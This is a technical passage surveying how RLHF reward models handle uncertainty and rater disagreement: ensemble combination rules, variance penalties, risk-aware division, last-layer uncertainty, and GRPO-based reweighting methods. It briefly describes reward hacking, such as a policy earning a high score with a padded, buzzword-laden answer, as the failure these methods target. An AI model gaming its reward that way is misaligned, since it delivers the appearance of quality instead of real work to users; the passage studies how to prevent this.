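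Sparse labels are the main obstacle to this approach. On a second dataset, about emotions, some of the 82 raters had labeled fewer than 100 posts, and some heads had no positive examples. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels, the shared network beat the majority-label classifier on four of the six emotions instead of two. Preference datasets have far fewer labels per rater. According to Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref's 189 raters labeled about 225 examples each, and the roughly 1,000 people who worked on HelpSteer2 labeled about 75 each. A developer could give each rater a head if it had a small, stable team who knew the specification, but not if it relied on a large crowd. But individual heads may not be necessary. On the hate speech data, a model trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly did about as well as the shared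 network with separate heads, with a correlation of 0.47. Training it still required labels from several raters for each post, to measure how much they disagreed.

The reward models that did better than guessing in Zhang and colleagues' tests all learned from several separate labels per item. The ensemble for facial expressions needed only majority labels for training, but Inoshita and Ueno still needed the separate votes to check that its uncertainty matched human disagreement. The number of labels per item limits how reliable the target can be. If the population of raters is split 60–40, three raters will all agree 28% of the time and four will all agree 16% of the time, so a fair number of contested items will look settled in the data. Ten raters will all agree less than 1% of the time. If the split is 90–10, four raters will miss the minority view about two-thirds of the time.

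Paying ten people to label every item would be expensive, but a distributional reward model can learn from a sample of items with many labels each and predict the spread of labels on other items. The sample should include requests near the specification's boundaries, because general preference data contain few of them. Ratings of each response, or at least the strength of each preference, help distinguish sharp conflict from indifference. Recording who gave each label makes it possible to distinguish a consistent reading of a rule from scattered mistakes, especially if some raters label the same item twice, since they are unlikely to repeat a careless mistake.

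## How do ensembles and variance penalties lower an uncertain reward?

An ensemble or a distributional reward model produces several possible scores for each response, but policy training requires a single number. Developers must choose a rule for combining the scores, which determines how much reward a response loses when the scores differ. The common rules are short formulas, and a derivation from June 2026 shows that three of them are special cases of one expression.

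### Six rules for ten scores

Suppose ten reward models score the same response. Eight give it +2 and two give it −2, perhaps because each model learned from a different rater and two raters read the specification as forbidding the response. The mean, μ, is 1.2. The sample variance, σ², is the sum of the squared distances from the mean divided by nine, which comes to 2.84. Its square root, the standard deviation σ, is 1.69.

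| Rule | Formula | Result for the ten scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | μ | 1.2 |
| Median | middle score | 2 |
| Minimum, or worst-case optimization (WCO) | lowest score | −2 |
| Uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) | μ − λσ² | 0.92 at λ = 0.1; −0.22 at λ = 0.5 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | μ − kσ | −0.49 at k = 1 |
| Lower quantile | score with a chosen share of members at or below it | −2 at 10%; 2 at 25% |

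Coste and colleagues introduced the mean, worst-case optimization (WCO) and uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) for reward model ensembles in 2023. The mean works well if the members make independent errors, because these partly cancel, but it doesn't penalize disagreement. The median protects against a few broken members because one extreme score barely moves it. It also hides disagreement for the same reason. If eight of ten members score an item +2 and the other two score it lower, the median is still +2, as it would be if all ten agreed.

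Using the lowest score in the ensemble makes sense if any single member might be the only one that is right. But this ignores the other scores, so the result includes any mistakes in the lowest one. It also lowers the reward more as the ensemble grows, even if the members are no less certain. With independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of twenty is 1.87 below.

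UWO and the mean minus standard deviation both penalize spread, but they scale differently. If a developer doubles every score, the standard deviation doubles and the variance quadruples, so λ needs retuning but k does not. The variance penalty is also nearly zero for small disagreements and heavy for large ones. The standard-deviation version is a lower confidence bound. *RewardUQ* (Yang, Stante and colleagues, 2026), which compares uncertainty estimates for reward models, uses bounds of this form. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of them lie below the bound at k = 1.

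Using a lower quantile as the reward doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve. Hahami and colleagues describe a 2024 reward model by Dorka that learns a distribution of scores, which can have several peaks. The policy is then trained on the lower quantiles of that distribution. With only ten scores, however, a quantile can jump, as it does in the example from −2 to 2 when the quantile level passes one fifth. The average of the worst scores, known as conditional value at risk, changes more smoothly, and is 0.4 for the worst five of the ten.

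### One formula behind three rules

Hahami and colleagues start from the probability distribution p of one response's score. They imagine an opponent who can replace p with another distribution, Q, to make the average score as low as possible. The opponent pays for each change, at a price of β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The *effective reward*, r̃, is the lowest total that the opponent can reach:

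r̃ = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) },

where E_Q[r] is the average score under Q. If changes were free, the opponent would put all the probability on the worst score. With the price, the opponent stops where shifting a little more probability would cost as much as it gains. To find that point, set the derivative with respect to Q(r) to zero and include a constant ν that keeps the total probability at one:

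r + β · (log Q(r) + 1) − β · log p(r) − ν = 0.

Solving for Q gives

Q*(r) = p(r) · e^(−r/β) / C, where C = E_p[e^(−r/β)].

The opponent therefore multiplies the probability of each score by a factor that grows exponentially as the score falls. The optimum of policy training has the same form, except that the factor grows as the reward rises.

The last step is to calculate the total. The logarithm of Q*/p is −r/β − log C, and its average under Q* is the KL divergence:

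KL(Q* ‖ p) = −E_Q*[r]/β − log C.

After multiplication by β, the first term cancels the average score in the opponent's total. What remains is

r̃ = −β · log E_p[e^(−r/β)].

Researchers in mathematical finance have long used this quantity, which they call the entropic risk measure. It never exceeds the mean, because the exponential curve bends upward, so low scores raise the average inside the logarithm more than high scores reduce it.

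The mean appears when β is large. Then r/β is small, and expanding the exponential and the logarithm gives

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ_3/(6β²) − …,

where κ_3 measures how lopsided the distribution is. Every term after the first shrinks toward zero as β grows. In terms of the opponent, changes have become so expensive that Q stays at p.

The minimum appears when β is small. Suppose an ensemble has K members and m of them share the lowest score, R_min. Taking that score out of the sum leaves

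r̃ = R_min − β · log( (1/K) · Σ e^(−(R_i − R_min)/β) ).

As β shrinks, the terms for all scores above the minimum vanish and the sum approaches m. The effective reward is then close to R_min + β · log(K/m), which approaches R_min as β goes to zero.

UWO appears when the scores follow a bell curve. For a normal distribution, the average of e^(−r/β) is exactly exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). Its logarithm times −β is

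r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β).

This is UWO with λ = 1/(2β), so a developer who has already set β would not need to tune λ. This assumes that the opponent's penalty coefficient, which governs caution about the reward, equals the β in the training objective, which governs drift from the reference policy. Hahami and colleagues set the two equal for convenience and say that the opponent's coefficient could instead be cβ, with c chosen by the developer. Then λ = 1/(2cβ), and the developer would have to tune c. Their paper is purely theoretical and does not test whether c = 1 works.

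### Eight to two

The ten scores show where the exact formula and its bell-curve version part ways.

| β | Probability that the opponent gives to −2 | Exact effective reward | Bell-curve formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 36% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 93% | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.2 | almost 100% | −1.68 | −5.9 |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | −1.84 | −13.0 |

At β = 1, the opponent raises the probability of a −2 score from 20% to 93%. The average score falls to −1.73, and adding the opponent's 1.27 penalty for the change gives −0.46. The bell-curve formula gives a slightly higher value than it should because it ignores that two scores are far below the mean and none are far above it.

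At β = 0.2, the bell-curve formula gives −5.9, although no member scored the response below −2. A bell curve has no lowest value, and a small β puts little penalty on changing the distribution, so the opponent can shift the whole curve down until its center is at −13, below every member's score. The exact formula can only move probability among scores that members gave. A developer could stop the bell-curve formula from going below the lowest member's score, but at small β it would then just return that score.

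The bell-curve formula can also lower the reward too little. If 99 members of a 100-member ensemble give +2 and one gives −2, the mean is 1.96. At β = 0.2, the formula lowers this only to 1.56, because one low score adds little variance, while the exact calculation lowers it to −1.08.

A contested item can look like this two-humped case. Raters who read a rule differently may reach opposite verdicts, with few in between. A bell curve instead peaks near 1.2, a score that no member gave. Hahami and colleagues take UWO's practical success as a sign that the scores in real ensembles usually form a single symmetric hump. That is plausible for members trained on the same pooled labels. Two humps are more likely when each member learns from a different rater, or when the reward model is categorical.

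The derivation treats p as doubt about one correct score, and Hahami and colleagues say the variance is useful only if it tracks this kind of doubt. When p instead describes a split among raters, the opponent's power gives the minority a near-veto. In the hundred-member example, one dissenter changes a strongly positive reward into a negative one. A developer might want that if the dissenter has seen a dangerous violation, but is unlikely to want it if the dispute is about length.

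Small ensembles make the exact formula hard to use. A sample of five or ten may contain none of the lowest plausible scores, which makes the estimate too high. If it does contain one, that score dominates the result at small β. Hahami and colleagues therefore recommend the bell-curve version as the default, although the variance estimated from K members still has a typical relative error of √(2/(K − 1)), or 71% with five members and 47% with ten. The bell-curve version also assumes the wrong distribution of scores for a contested item.

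### The same formula with the sign reversed

A second derivation in the same paper leads to a bonus for uncertainty. It treats training as an inference about which responses are good. Shift all rewards so that the highest possible one is zero, and suppose that a response with reward r is good with probability e^(r/β). If r is uncertain, the probability that the response is good is the average, E_p[e^(r/β)]. Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the starting belief, gives

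π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · E_p[e^(r/β)],

which is the usual optimum with the effective reward

r̃ = β · log E_p[e^(r/β)].

For a normal distribution, this equals μ + σ²/(2β). In the eight-to-two example at β = 1, the effective reward is 1.78, above the mean of 1.2.

The bonus arises because raising a reward increases its exponential more than lowering the reward by the same amount decreases it. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, one with a certain reward of 0 and the other with a reward of +2 or −2 with equal probability. At β = 1, the uncertain response receives a factor of (7.39 + 0.14)/2, or 3.76, and the certain one receives 1, so the trained policy gives the uncertain response 3.76 times as often. The pessimistic formula reverses this ratio, making the certain response 3.76 times as likely as the uncertain one.

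Both results follow from their premises, so the mathematics does not determine whether uncertainty should lower or raise a reward. A bonus for uncertainty is useful while developers are still collecting labels, because raters then see responses on which the reward model is uncertain and can correct its mistakes. Without new labels, those mistakes remain, and a bonus would push the policy further toward responses that the reward model has overrated.

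### Dividing by the variance

Subtracting a penalty moves the policy away from uncertain responses. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, instead divide the reward by its variance, so an uncertain reward has less effect on the policy, whether it is high or low. They define *risk* as the probability that a policy trained on a noisy reward scores no higher than the reference policy on the true reward, and look for the update that minimizes this risk.

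Suppose the estimated rewards equal the true rewards plus normally distributed errors with covariance matrix Σ. An update shifts probability between responses in some direction v, and its estimated gain is then normal, with mean v·r* and variance vᵀΣv, where r* is the true reward. Banerjee and colleagues show that the risk is

Φ( −v·r* / √(vᵀΣv) ),

where v is the direction that training would take with the true reward. The safest direction has the most true gain per unit of noise. They prove that training finds it if the limit on the size of the update is measured with Σ itself, so that a shift toward a response with a noisy score counts as a longer step.

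If the errors on different responses are independent, the same direction comes from replacing each reward R with

S = (R − c) / σ²,

where c is the average reward for that request, with each response weighted by 1/σ². Compare two responses that each score one point above c. If the first has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 4, their new scores are 1 and 0.25. A response one point below c with a variance of 4 gets −0.25. Under UWO with λ = 0.5, a variance of 4 costs two points wherever the response started, so +1 becomes −1 and −1 becomes −3. Division leaves an uncertain response near its frequency under the reference policy, whereas subtraction makes it rarer.

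The guarantee holds only if the errors are normal, the developer knows Σ, and the update is so small that no response's probability could reach zero. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that full responses from a language model break the last condition. A response's probability is the product of hundreds of token probabilities, so the update would have to be smaller than a computer can represent. Their practical method, Risk-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO), uses S with the ordinary KL penalty but lacks the proof of lowest risk.

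They measured how much this compromise hurts performance on 512 prompts with 16 candidate responses each, where they could solve the problem exactly. When the reference policy made the most likely candidate 20 times as probable as the least likely, the best possible update failed to improve on the reference policy 23% of the time. Ordinary training with a KL limit failed 32% of the time, UWO with λ = 0.1 failed 31%, and RAPO failed 27%.

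They then trained two language models with PPO. The true reward came from a separate reward model trained on human preferences. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the risk under ordinary PPO rose from 28% at the tightest limit on drift to 64% at the loosest. UWO's risk rose from 27% to 62%, while RAPO's stayed between 5% and 7%. With the smaller Pythia-1.4B, the methods had nearly equal risks at tight limits. At the loosest limit, the risk was 38% for ordinary PPO, 37% for UWO and 25% for RAPO.

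These results favor division, but the comparison has weaknesses. Risk measures only whether a policy beat its starting point, so it ranks a method with small, reliable gains above one with larger gains and occasional failures. The paper also gives conflicting counts of the Qwen samples, about 20 in its text and 60 to 69 in a table. The reward models were weak, choosing the preferred response on only 58.6% of held-out pairs. The PPO runs tested UWO only at λ = 0.1, which Banerjee and colleagues report as Coste and colleagues' best setting.

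By the June 2026 formula, λ = 0.1 corresponds to β = 5. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, which corresponds to a λ between 5 and 50. The comparison is rough because reward scales differ between studies, but it suggests that the penalty UWO uses in practice is far weaker than the formula implies. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tuned λ may be compensating for poor variance estimates. In Banerjee and colleagues' artificial problems with 50 to 500 options, raising λ to 1 increased the risk from 16% to 19% with no penalty to between 26% and 33%.

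Dividing by the variance also requires a reasonable estimate of it. In another artificial test, ignoring uncertainty gave a risk of 3.4%. Dividing by a variance estimated from five ensemble members lowered the risk to 2.3%, but using only three members raised it to 5.2%.

### How much of the variance matters

Banerjee and colleagues also measured how much ten reward models disagree on RewardBench. The models are not fully independent, because they share one frozen language model, Gemma-2B-it, and differ only in the final layer that turns its output into a score. They were also trained on the same preference data, about 50,000 pairs. Scores run from 1 to 20.

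| RewardBench category | Median variance of the preferred response's score | Median variance of the gap between the two responses |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Chat, hard | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

The variance of single scores can overstate how much ensemble members disagree about which response is better. Comparisons fix only the gaps between scores, so one member can score everything two points higher than another, which adds variance without any such disagreement. For safety responses, the last column gives much less cause for concern than the variance of 5.14, which is a standard deviation of 2.3 points. On reasoning, the members' scores varied about as much as elsewhere, but they almost always agreed on the gap.

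If offsets add the same amount of variance to every response, subtracting a variance penalty lowers every reward by the same extra amount, which doesn't affect how the responses compare. Dividing by the variance does affect the comparison, because adding the same amount to variances of 1 and 4 brings their ratio closer to 1. Yang and colleagues address this problem during training with a term that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. They call this step crucial and often overlooked.

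The safety figure also does not measure performance on contested requests, because each RewardBench pair has one accepted and one rejected response and no record of whether raters disagreed. Disagreement among ensemble members trained on the same pairs mainly reflects model uncertainty.

### Cheaper sources of variance

A full ensemble loads several complete reward models and runs all of them on every response, which takes a lot of memory and computation when the models are large. Researchers have reduced these demands by having the models share more of their parameters.

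| Method | What differs between members | Work for each scored response |
|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | The whole model | One pass through each model |
| LoRA members | Small added matrices in a shared model | One pass with each set of matrices |
| Several heads | Only the final layers | One pass, then several small calculations |
| Bayesian last layer | No separate members | One pass, then one matrix calculation |

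LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model and trains small matrices added to its layers. Building an ensemble this way saves memory, but the model must still process every response once for each ensemble member. Several heads on one shared model need only one pass per response. In Banerjee and colleagues' setup, training the first complete reward model took 51 hours, and training ten heads on top of it took another 7 hours. Storing ten separate models would have taken about 90 gigabytes instead of 9.

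A Bayesian last layer calculates uncertainty from a single model instead of an ensemble. The model converts a request and response into a list of numbers, z, called an *embedding*, and a final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are uncertain because the training data are limited. If the matrix H summarizes how tightly the training comparisons constrain the weights, the standard deviation of the score is √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

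Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use a closely related formula in their method, AdvPO. For an embedding e, the uncertainty is

U = b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = ωI + Σ e_i e_iᵀ.

The sum runs over all responses in the training data, I is the identity matrix, ω is a small constant that makes M invertible, and b sets the width of the interval. For example, if ω = 1 and the embeddings are two-dimensional with unit length, 99 training responses along the first axis and 3 along the second give M diagonal entries of 100 and 4. A new response has an uncertainty of 0.1b along the well-covered axis and 0.5b along the sparse one. The formula is an approximation for real models because its proof assumes an infinitely wide network.

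These formulas handle contested items poorly because they don't include raters' votes. For the same embeddings, M is identical whether raters agreed on every training pair or split on all of them. The full Bayesian version does react to splits, but unhelpfully. It weights each comparison by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted preference probability, so a comparison near 60–40 reduces the estimated uncertainty about five times as much as one near 95–5. Yang and colleagues omit these weights to save computation. In either version, the estimated uncertainty mostly measures how unfamiliar a response is.

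AdvPO also applies its uncertainty differently from UWO. UWO penalizes each response individually, which assumes a separate worst case for each. AdvPO uses the worst case over a single set of final-layer weights, shared by all responses and restricted to the confidence region. If g is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of a set of acceptable reference responses, the total penalty is b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g). This penalty is milder because errors that would raise some scores and lower others can cancel. It is also less specific, because a few contested requests barely change the average, and an individual response loses reward mainly if it moves in the same direction as the policy's overall drift.

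Zhang, Ton and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on HH-RLHF and a set of Reddit summaries, then had GPT-4 and human labelers compare pairs of responses. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost. The rest were ties.

| AdvPO against | HH-RLHF, won–lost | Summaries, won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31–20 | 75–18 |
| PPO with the same reference responses | 35.5–25 | 55–39 |
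| Last-layer uncertainty, subtracted for each response | 36–24.5 | 67–30 |
| Three smaller reward models with a variance penalty | 43–30.5 | 77–20 |
| Five LoRA members with an uncertainty penalty | 65.5–19 | 84–16 |

Much of the large advantage on summaries came from the reference responses, since the advantage shrank from 57 percentage points to 16 when PPO used them too (second row). The ensemble in the fourth row used three 3-billion-parameter models to match AdvPO's total size. The result therefore supports using one large model over three small ones of the same total size, but it does not show that last-layer uncertainty is better than an ensemble whose members are each as large as AdvPO's model.

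### Which estimate to trust

Yang and colleagues compared four methods that need little compute, under the same conditions: several heads, LoRA members, a Bayesian last layer, and repeated predictions with parts of the last hidden layer randomly switched off. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with up to 8 billion on three preference datasets. Their ranking score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones. A prediction counts as confident if the score intervals of the two responses do not overlap.

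On RewardBench, the Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings but fell behind the separate heads when the training data came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 pairs. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian layer and the separate heads, which keep the underlying model frozen, did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model. The two methods that adjust more of the network did better when starting from a general-purpose language model. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which Yang and colleagues attribute to overconfidence.

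The methods hardly differed in calibration. In the two models examined closely, predicted preference probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average, and the error of the confidence bounds was below 0.01. The bound error counts only bounds that exclude the observed frequency, so an uninformative interval from 0 to 1 would have no error. The ranking score partly corrects for this, because very wide intervals overlap and the score gives no credit for confidence when they do.

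The comparison in *RewardUQ* used one verdict per pair and trained no policies. Its statistical model assigns all randomness in the labels to the Bradley-Terry formula and treats the reward as fixed but imperfectly known. A method can therefore do well in the comparison without identifying which requests raters disagree about.

### Pessimism inside the reward model

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the caution into the reward model. Hahami and colleagues describe this as fine-tuning the reward model to be pessimistic, rather than combining an ensemble's scores afterward. Policy training can then use the model's single score directly, without estimating variance or setting λ for each run.

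A single compliance score can be low either because the response violates the specification or because the reward model's estimate is uncertain. An ensemble or a distributional model gives the mean and the spread separately, so a developer can change the uncertainty penalty without retraining the reward model, or send a response with a high mean and a wide spread back to the raters.

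## When does a penalty change what the policy does on a contested request?

A penalty changes the policy only if it changes the differences between the rewards for responses to the same request. The policy divides its probability among those responses, and lowering all their rewards by the same amount doesn't change that division. On the six-to-four request, a variance penalty can therefore lower the rewards of both responses by the same large amount while the trained model still gives the full answer 98% of the time.

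### What cancels

Suppose the developer subtracts an amount c from the reward of every response to request x. The optimum of policy training becomes

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − c)/β) / Σ π_ref(y′|x) · exp((r(x, y′) − c)/β),

where the sum runs over all responses y′. The factor exp(−c/β) appears in the numerator and in every term of the sum, so it cancels. With a variance penalty and two responses,

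log-odds of A over B = log-odds under π_ref + [(μ_A − μ_B) − λ(σ_A² − σ_B²)] / β.

A variance penalty changes the odds between two responses only if their reward variances differ. Suppose the full answer, A, has a mean reward of 1.0 and the refusal, B, has a mean of 0.6, about the gap implied by a six-to-four vote, and both have a variance of 1. At β = 0.1 with an even reference policy, the odds of A over B are 55 to 1. A penalty with λ = 0.5 lowers the rewards to 0.5 and 0.1 but leaves the odds at 55 to 1, as would a penalty with λ = 50.

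When raters vote between two responses, the votes have the same variance for both, because every vote for A is a vote against B. If 60% of raters choose A, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for A and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for B. A penalty based only on variances estimated from such votes is therefore the same for both responses and always cancels when they are compared.

The penalty also doesn't reflect uncertainty about which response is better, because it depends on the variance of each score rather than the variance of the difference between them. If the scores for A and B each have a variance of 1, the variance of the difference can range from 0, when all ensemble members agree on the difference, to 4, when members that score A above its mean score B equally far below its mean.

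The variances can differ when raters judge each response separately. Perhaps most raters find the full answer (A) acceptable and a few see a serious violation, while nearly everyone finds the refusal (B) mildly unhelpful. With variances of 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, a penalty at λ = 0.5 lowers A to 0.25 and B to 0.35. The model then gives the full answer 27% of the time instead of 98%. This change occurs because raters disagree more about the full answer than about the refusal, a difference that comparisons alone cannot show.

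### A third response

The example now includes response C, a partial answer that nearly all raters accept, with a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.1. The reference policy gives all three responses equally often, and β is still 0.1.

| λ | Rewards of A, B and C after the penalty | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.7 | 94% | 2% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.69 | 88% | 2% | 11% |
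| 0.33 | 0.67, 0.27, 0.67 | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.65 | 18% | under 1% | 81% |
| 1 | 0, −0.4, 0.6 | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 99.7% |

The penalty leaves the odds of A over B at 55 to 1 in every row. It moves probability from both of these contested responses to the uncontested one, whether or not the developer would want that response.

C overtakes A when λ exceeds the difference in their means divided by the difference in their variances, which here is 0.3/0.9, or one third. β does not affect this threshold, but it does affect the size of the shift. At β = 1, a penalty of λ = 0.5 raises C's share only from 31% to 41%. Strong optimization amplifies the effect of small differences in penalty, as it does with small differences in votes.

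C must also be a response that the model already gives fairly often. If the reference policy gives C only 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and B, the same penalty leaves A at 90% and raises C to 8%. Training may take a long time to get that far, because the policy learns from responses it samples, and eight samples would include C only about 8% of the time.

### Turning down a whole request

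A developer can instead multiply every reward for a contested request by a weight w between 0 and 1. Subtracting a constant leaves the gap between A and B alone, but multiplying shrinks it. Banerjee and colleagues' division by the variance has this effect when all the responses are equally uncertain. The objective for the request is then

w · mean reward − β · KL = w · (mean reward − (β/w) · KL).

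Multiplying the rewards for this request by a weight w leads to the same best policy as keeping the full rewards and changing the KL coefficient from β to β/w. With w = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the effective coefficient is 1. The trained model then matches the vote, giving the full answer 60% of the time, only if the reference policy gives it half the time.

| Weight w | Effective β | Full answers if the reference policy gives 10% | If it gives 50% | If it gives 90% |
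|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 87% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 14% | 60% | 93% |
| 0 | no reward | 10% | 50% | 90% |

Down-weighting therefore keeps the trained model close to the reference policy on the contested request. If the reference policy usually refused, the trained model will usually refuse, even though most raters chose the full answer. The table shows the request in isolation. In a real network, training on uncontested requests also changes how the model handles contested ones, and this effect is larger when the contested request's own reward is weak.

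The effect of the weight w depends on which terms it multiplies. If w multiplies both the reward and the drift penalty, the best policy for that request does not change. The request only has less influence on the parameters it shares with other requests.

### How GRPO removes the weight

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has become a mainstream algorithm for policy training, according to Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. For each request, the policy writes a group of responses and the reward model scores them. Each response then receives an *advantage*, a measure of how much better it scored than the rest of its group:

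A_i = (r_i − m) / s,

where m is the mean of the group's rewards and s their standard deviation. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to its size.

GRPO computes each response's advantage as (r_i − m)/s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. This formula cancels both a constant penalty and a constant weight. Subtracting c from every reward lowers m by c, so r_i − m stays the same. Multiplying every reward by w multiplies both r_i − m and s by w, which cancels in the division. Scaling down the rewards on contested requests therefore changes nothing under GRPO.

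The division also removes information about how far apart the scores are. If a group consists of four copies of A and four of B, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the gap between the scores is 0.04, 0.4 or 4. A request on which raters split six to four then moves the policy as much as one on which they nearly all agreed. Real groups contain more than two distinct scores, but the division still removes the group's overall spread.

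A penalty that differs between responses still has an effect. Suppose a group contains three As, three Bs and two Cs, with the means and variances from the earlier example.

| Response | Advantage without a penalty | Advantage with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1.26 | +0.49 |
| B | −0.98 | −1.25 |
| C | −0.42 | +1.14 |

The penalty reverses the training signal for C, which the policy would otherwise have learned to avoid. In a group with only As and Bs, the penalty would not change the advantages.

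A developer can give a contested request less influence by applying the weight after the division, either to the advantages or to the part of the loss that contains them. The developer can also drop the division, as in Dr. GRPO, a variant whose advantage is r_i − m. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness* that Dr. GRPO omits the division to avoid a biased gradient. Without the division, a weight on the rewards scales the update, but a constant penalty still cancels.

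### Weighting by the width of an interval

Pan and colleagues apply their weight to the advantage. They illustrate the problem with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good short answer scores 8, and a long one padded with bold text and repeated buzzwords scores 20. The high score raises the group mean to 9, so the good answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one gets +1.66.

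Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling (UARM) trains the reward model to predict a series of quantiles. For the 90% quantile, for example, the training loss weights an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so the loss is lowest at the value that nine in ten scores fall below. UARM uses the median as the reward.

The quantiles divide the range of scores into bands. For each held-out response, Pan and colleagues start from the narrowest block of neighboring bands and count how many bands it takes to include the actual score. They choose the number that is enough for 90% of these responses. The interval for a new response is the narrowest block with that many bands, and a wide interval means an unreliable score.

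To obtain the weight, they convert the width φ_i into a noise variance, n_i = (φ_i/z)², where z is 1.645 for a 90% interval. They then estimate how much of the variance in the group's rewards is real:

v = max(0, s² − average n_i) + a small constant.

The new advantage is

Ã_i = v / (v + n_i) · (r_i − m) / √v.

The conversion makes UARM more cautious than its assumptions require. A 90% interval of a bell curve is 2z standard deviations wide, so dividing the full width by z doubles the standard deviation and makes the noise variance four times too large.

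If every response in a group is equally uncertain, with noise variance n below s², the formula simplifies to

Ã_i = √(1 − n/s²) · A_i,

leaving aside the small constant. Pan and colleagues describe this case as a return to standard GRPO, but the square root remains, and it turns down a request whose responses are all uncertain. When noise accounts for half of the group's variance, the advantages shrink to 71% of their usual size, and at nine tenths they shrink to 32%. If noise matches or exceeds the variance, almost nothing is left.

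That last case applies to the group of As, Bs and Cs. Its rewards have a variance of 0.03, far below the average noise of 0.78, so UARM would reduce all the advantages nearly to zero. Because the weight is never negative, C's advantage would stay slightly negative. The variance penalty moved the policy toward C, whereas UARM would leave it near the reference policy.

Pan and colleagues tested the reward model on three datasets, HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, starting from an existing reward model based on Llama 3. They kept the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals and measured how well the predicted scores fitted the actual ones. If the uncertainty estimate is good, the model should score these responses accurately. The table shows R², where 1 is a perfect fit.

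| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half chosen at random | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best competing method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

UARM performs much better than an ensemble but only slightly better than the best competitor. According to the abstract, it also reduces reward hacking, but the experiments did not include training a policy, and the paper leaves tests of online training to future work. The effect of the reweighted advantages on a model's behavior is therefore unknown.

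Either model uncertainty or rater disagreement can widen the interval. The experiments used one score per response as the target, so they do not show how much of the width comes from disagreement. A 90% interval can also leave out a dissenting tenth of the raters. The guarantee that the interval is reliable for each response assumes a distribution with a single peak, which a contested rule may not produce.

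### When the sign of an advantage is in doubt

The sign of a response's advantage determines whether training makes that response more or less likely, so Ono and colleagues ask how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign. Their method, Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), does not need an ensemble or the reward model's training data.

If the weights in the reward model's final layer change by δ, a response's advantage under Dr. GRPO changes by δ · (h_i − h̄), where h_i is the response's embedding and h̄ is the group's average embedding. The most damaging change points directly against h_i − h̄, so the smallest change that can flip the sign has length

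Δ_i = |A_i| / ‖h_i − h̄‖.

This radius is small if the response scored close to the group average or if its embedding is far from the group's average embedding. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_i, where Δ_i is the radius and ε is the size of change the developer wants to guard against. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.2, but the first is at a distance of 1 from the average embedding and the second at a distance of 4. Their radii are 0.2 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, their weights are 0.5 and −1, so the first advantage falls to 0.1 and the second becomes −0.2. A chosen share of each batch receives negative weights, because ε is set at a quantile of the radii and the weights can fall below zero.

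In a group with only two distinct responses, A and B, both have the same radius, which is the gap between their scores divided by the distance between their embeddings. SignCert-PO then acts as a single weight on the whole request, and Dr. GRPO does not cancel it. If the gap is narrow and the responses are very different, such as a full answer and a refusal, the weight could fall below zero, and training would then favor the response that the minority of raters chose. Suppose ε times the distance is 0.6 and the gap is 0.405. The effective gap is then −0.195, and at β = 0.1 with an even reference policy, the full answer's share drops from 98% to about 12%.

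Ono and colleagues considered using a single worst case for all responses, as AdvPO does, but rejected it. Advantages in a group sum to zero whatever the final layer's weights are, so the worst case for their sum is always zero. A shared worst case for the average reward gives a correction that does not depend on which responses have reliable scores.

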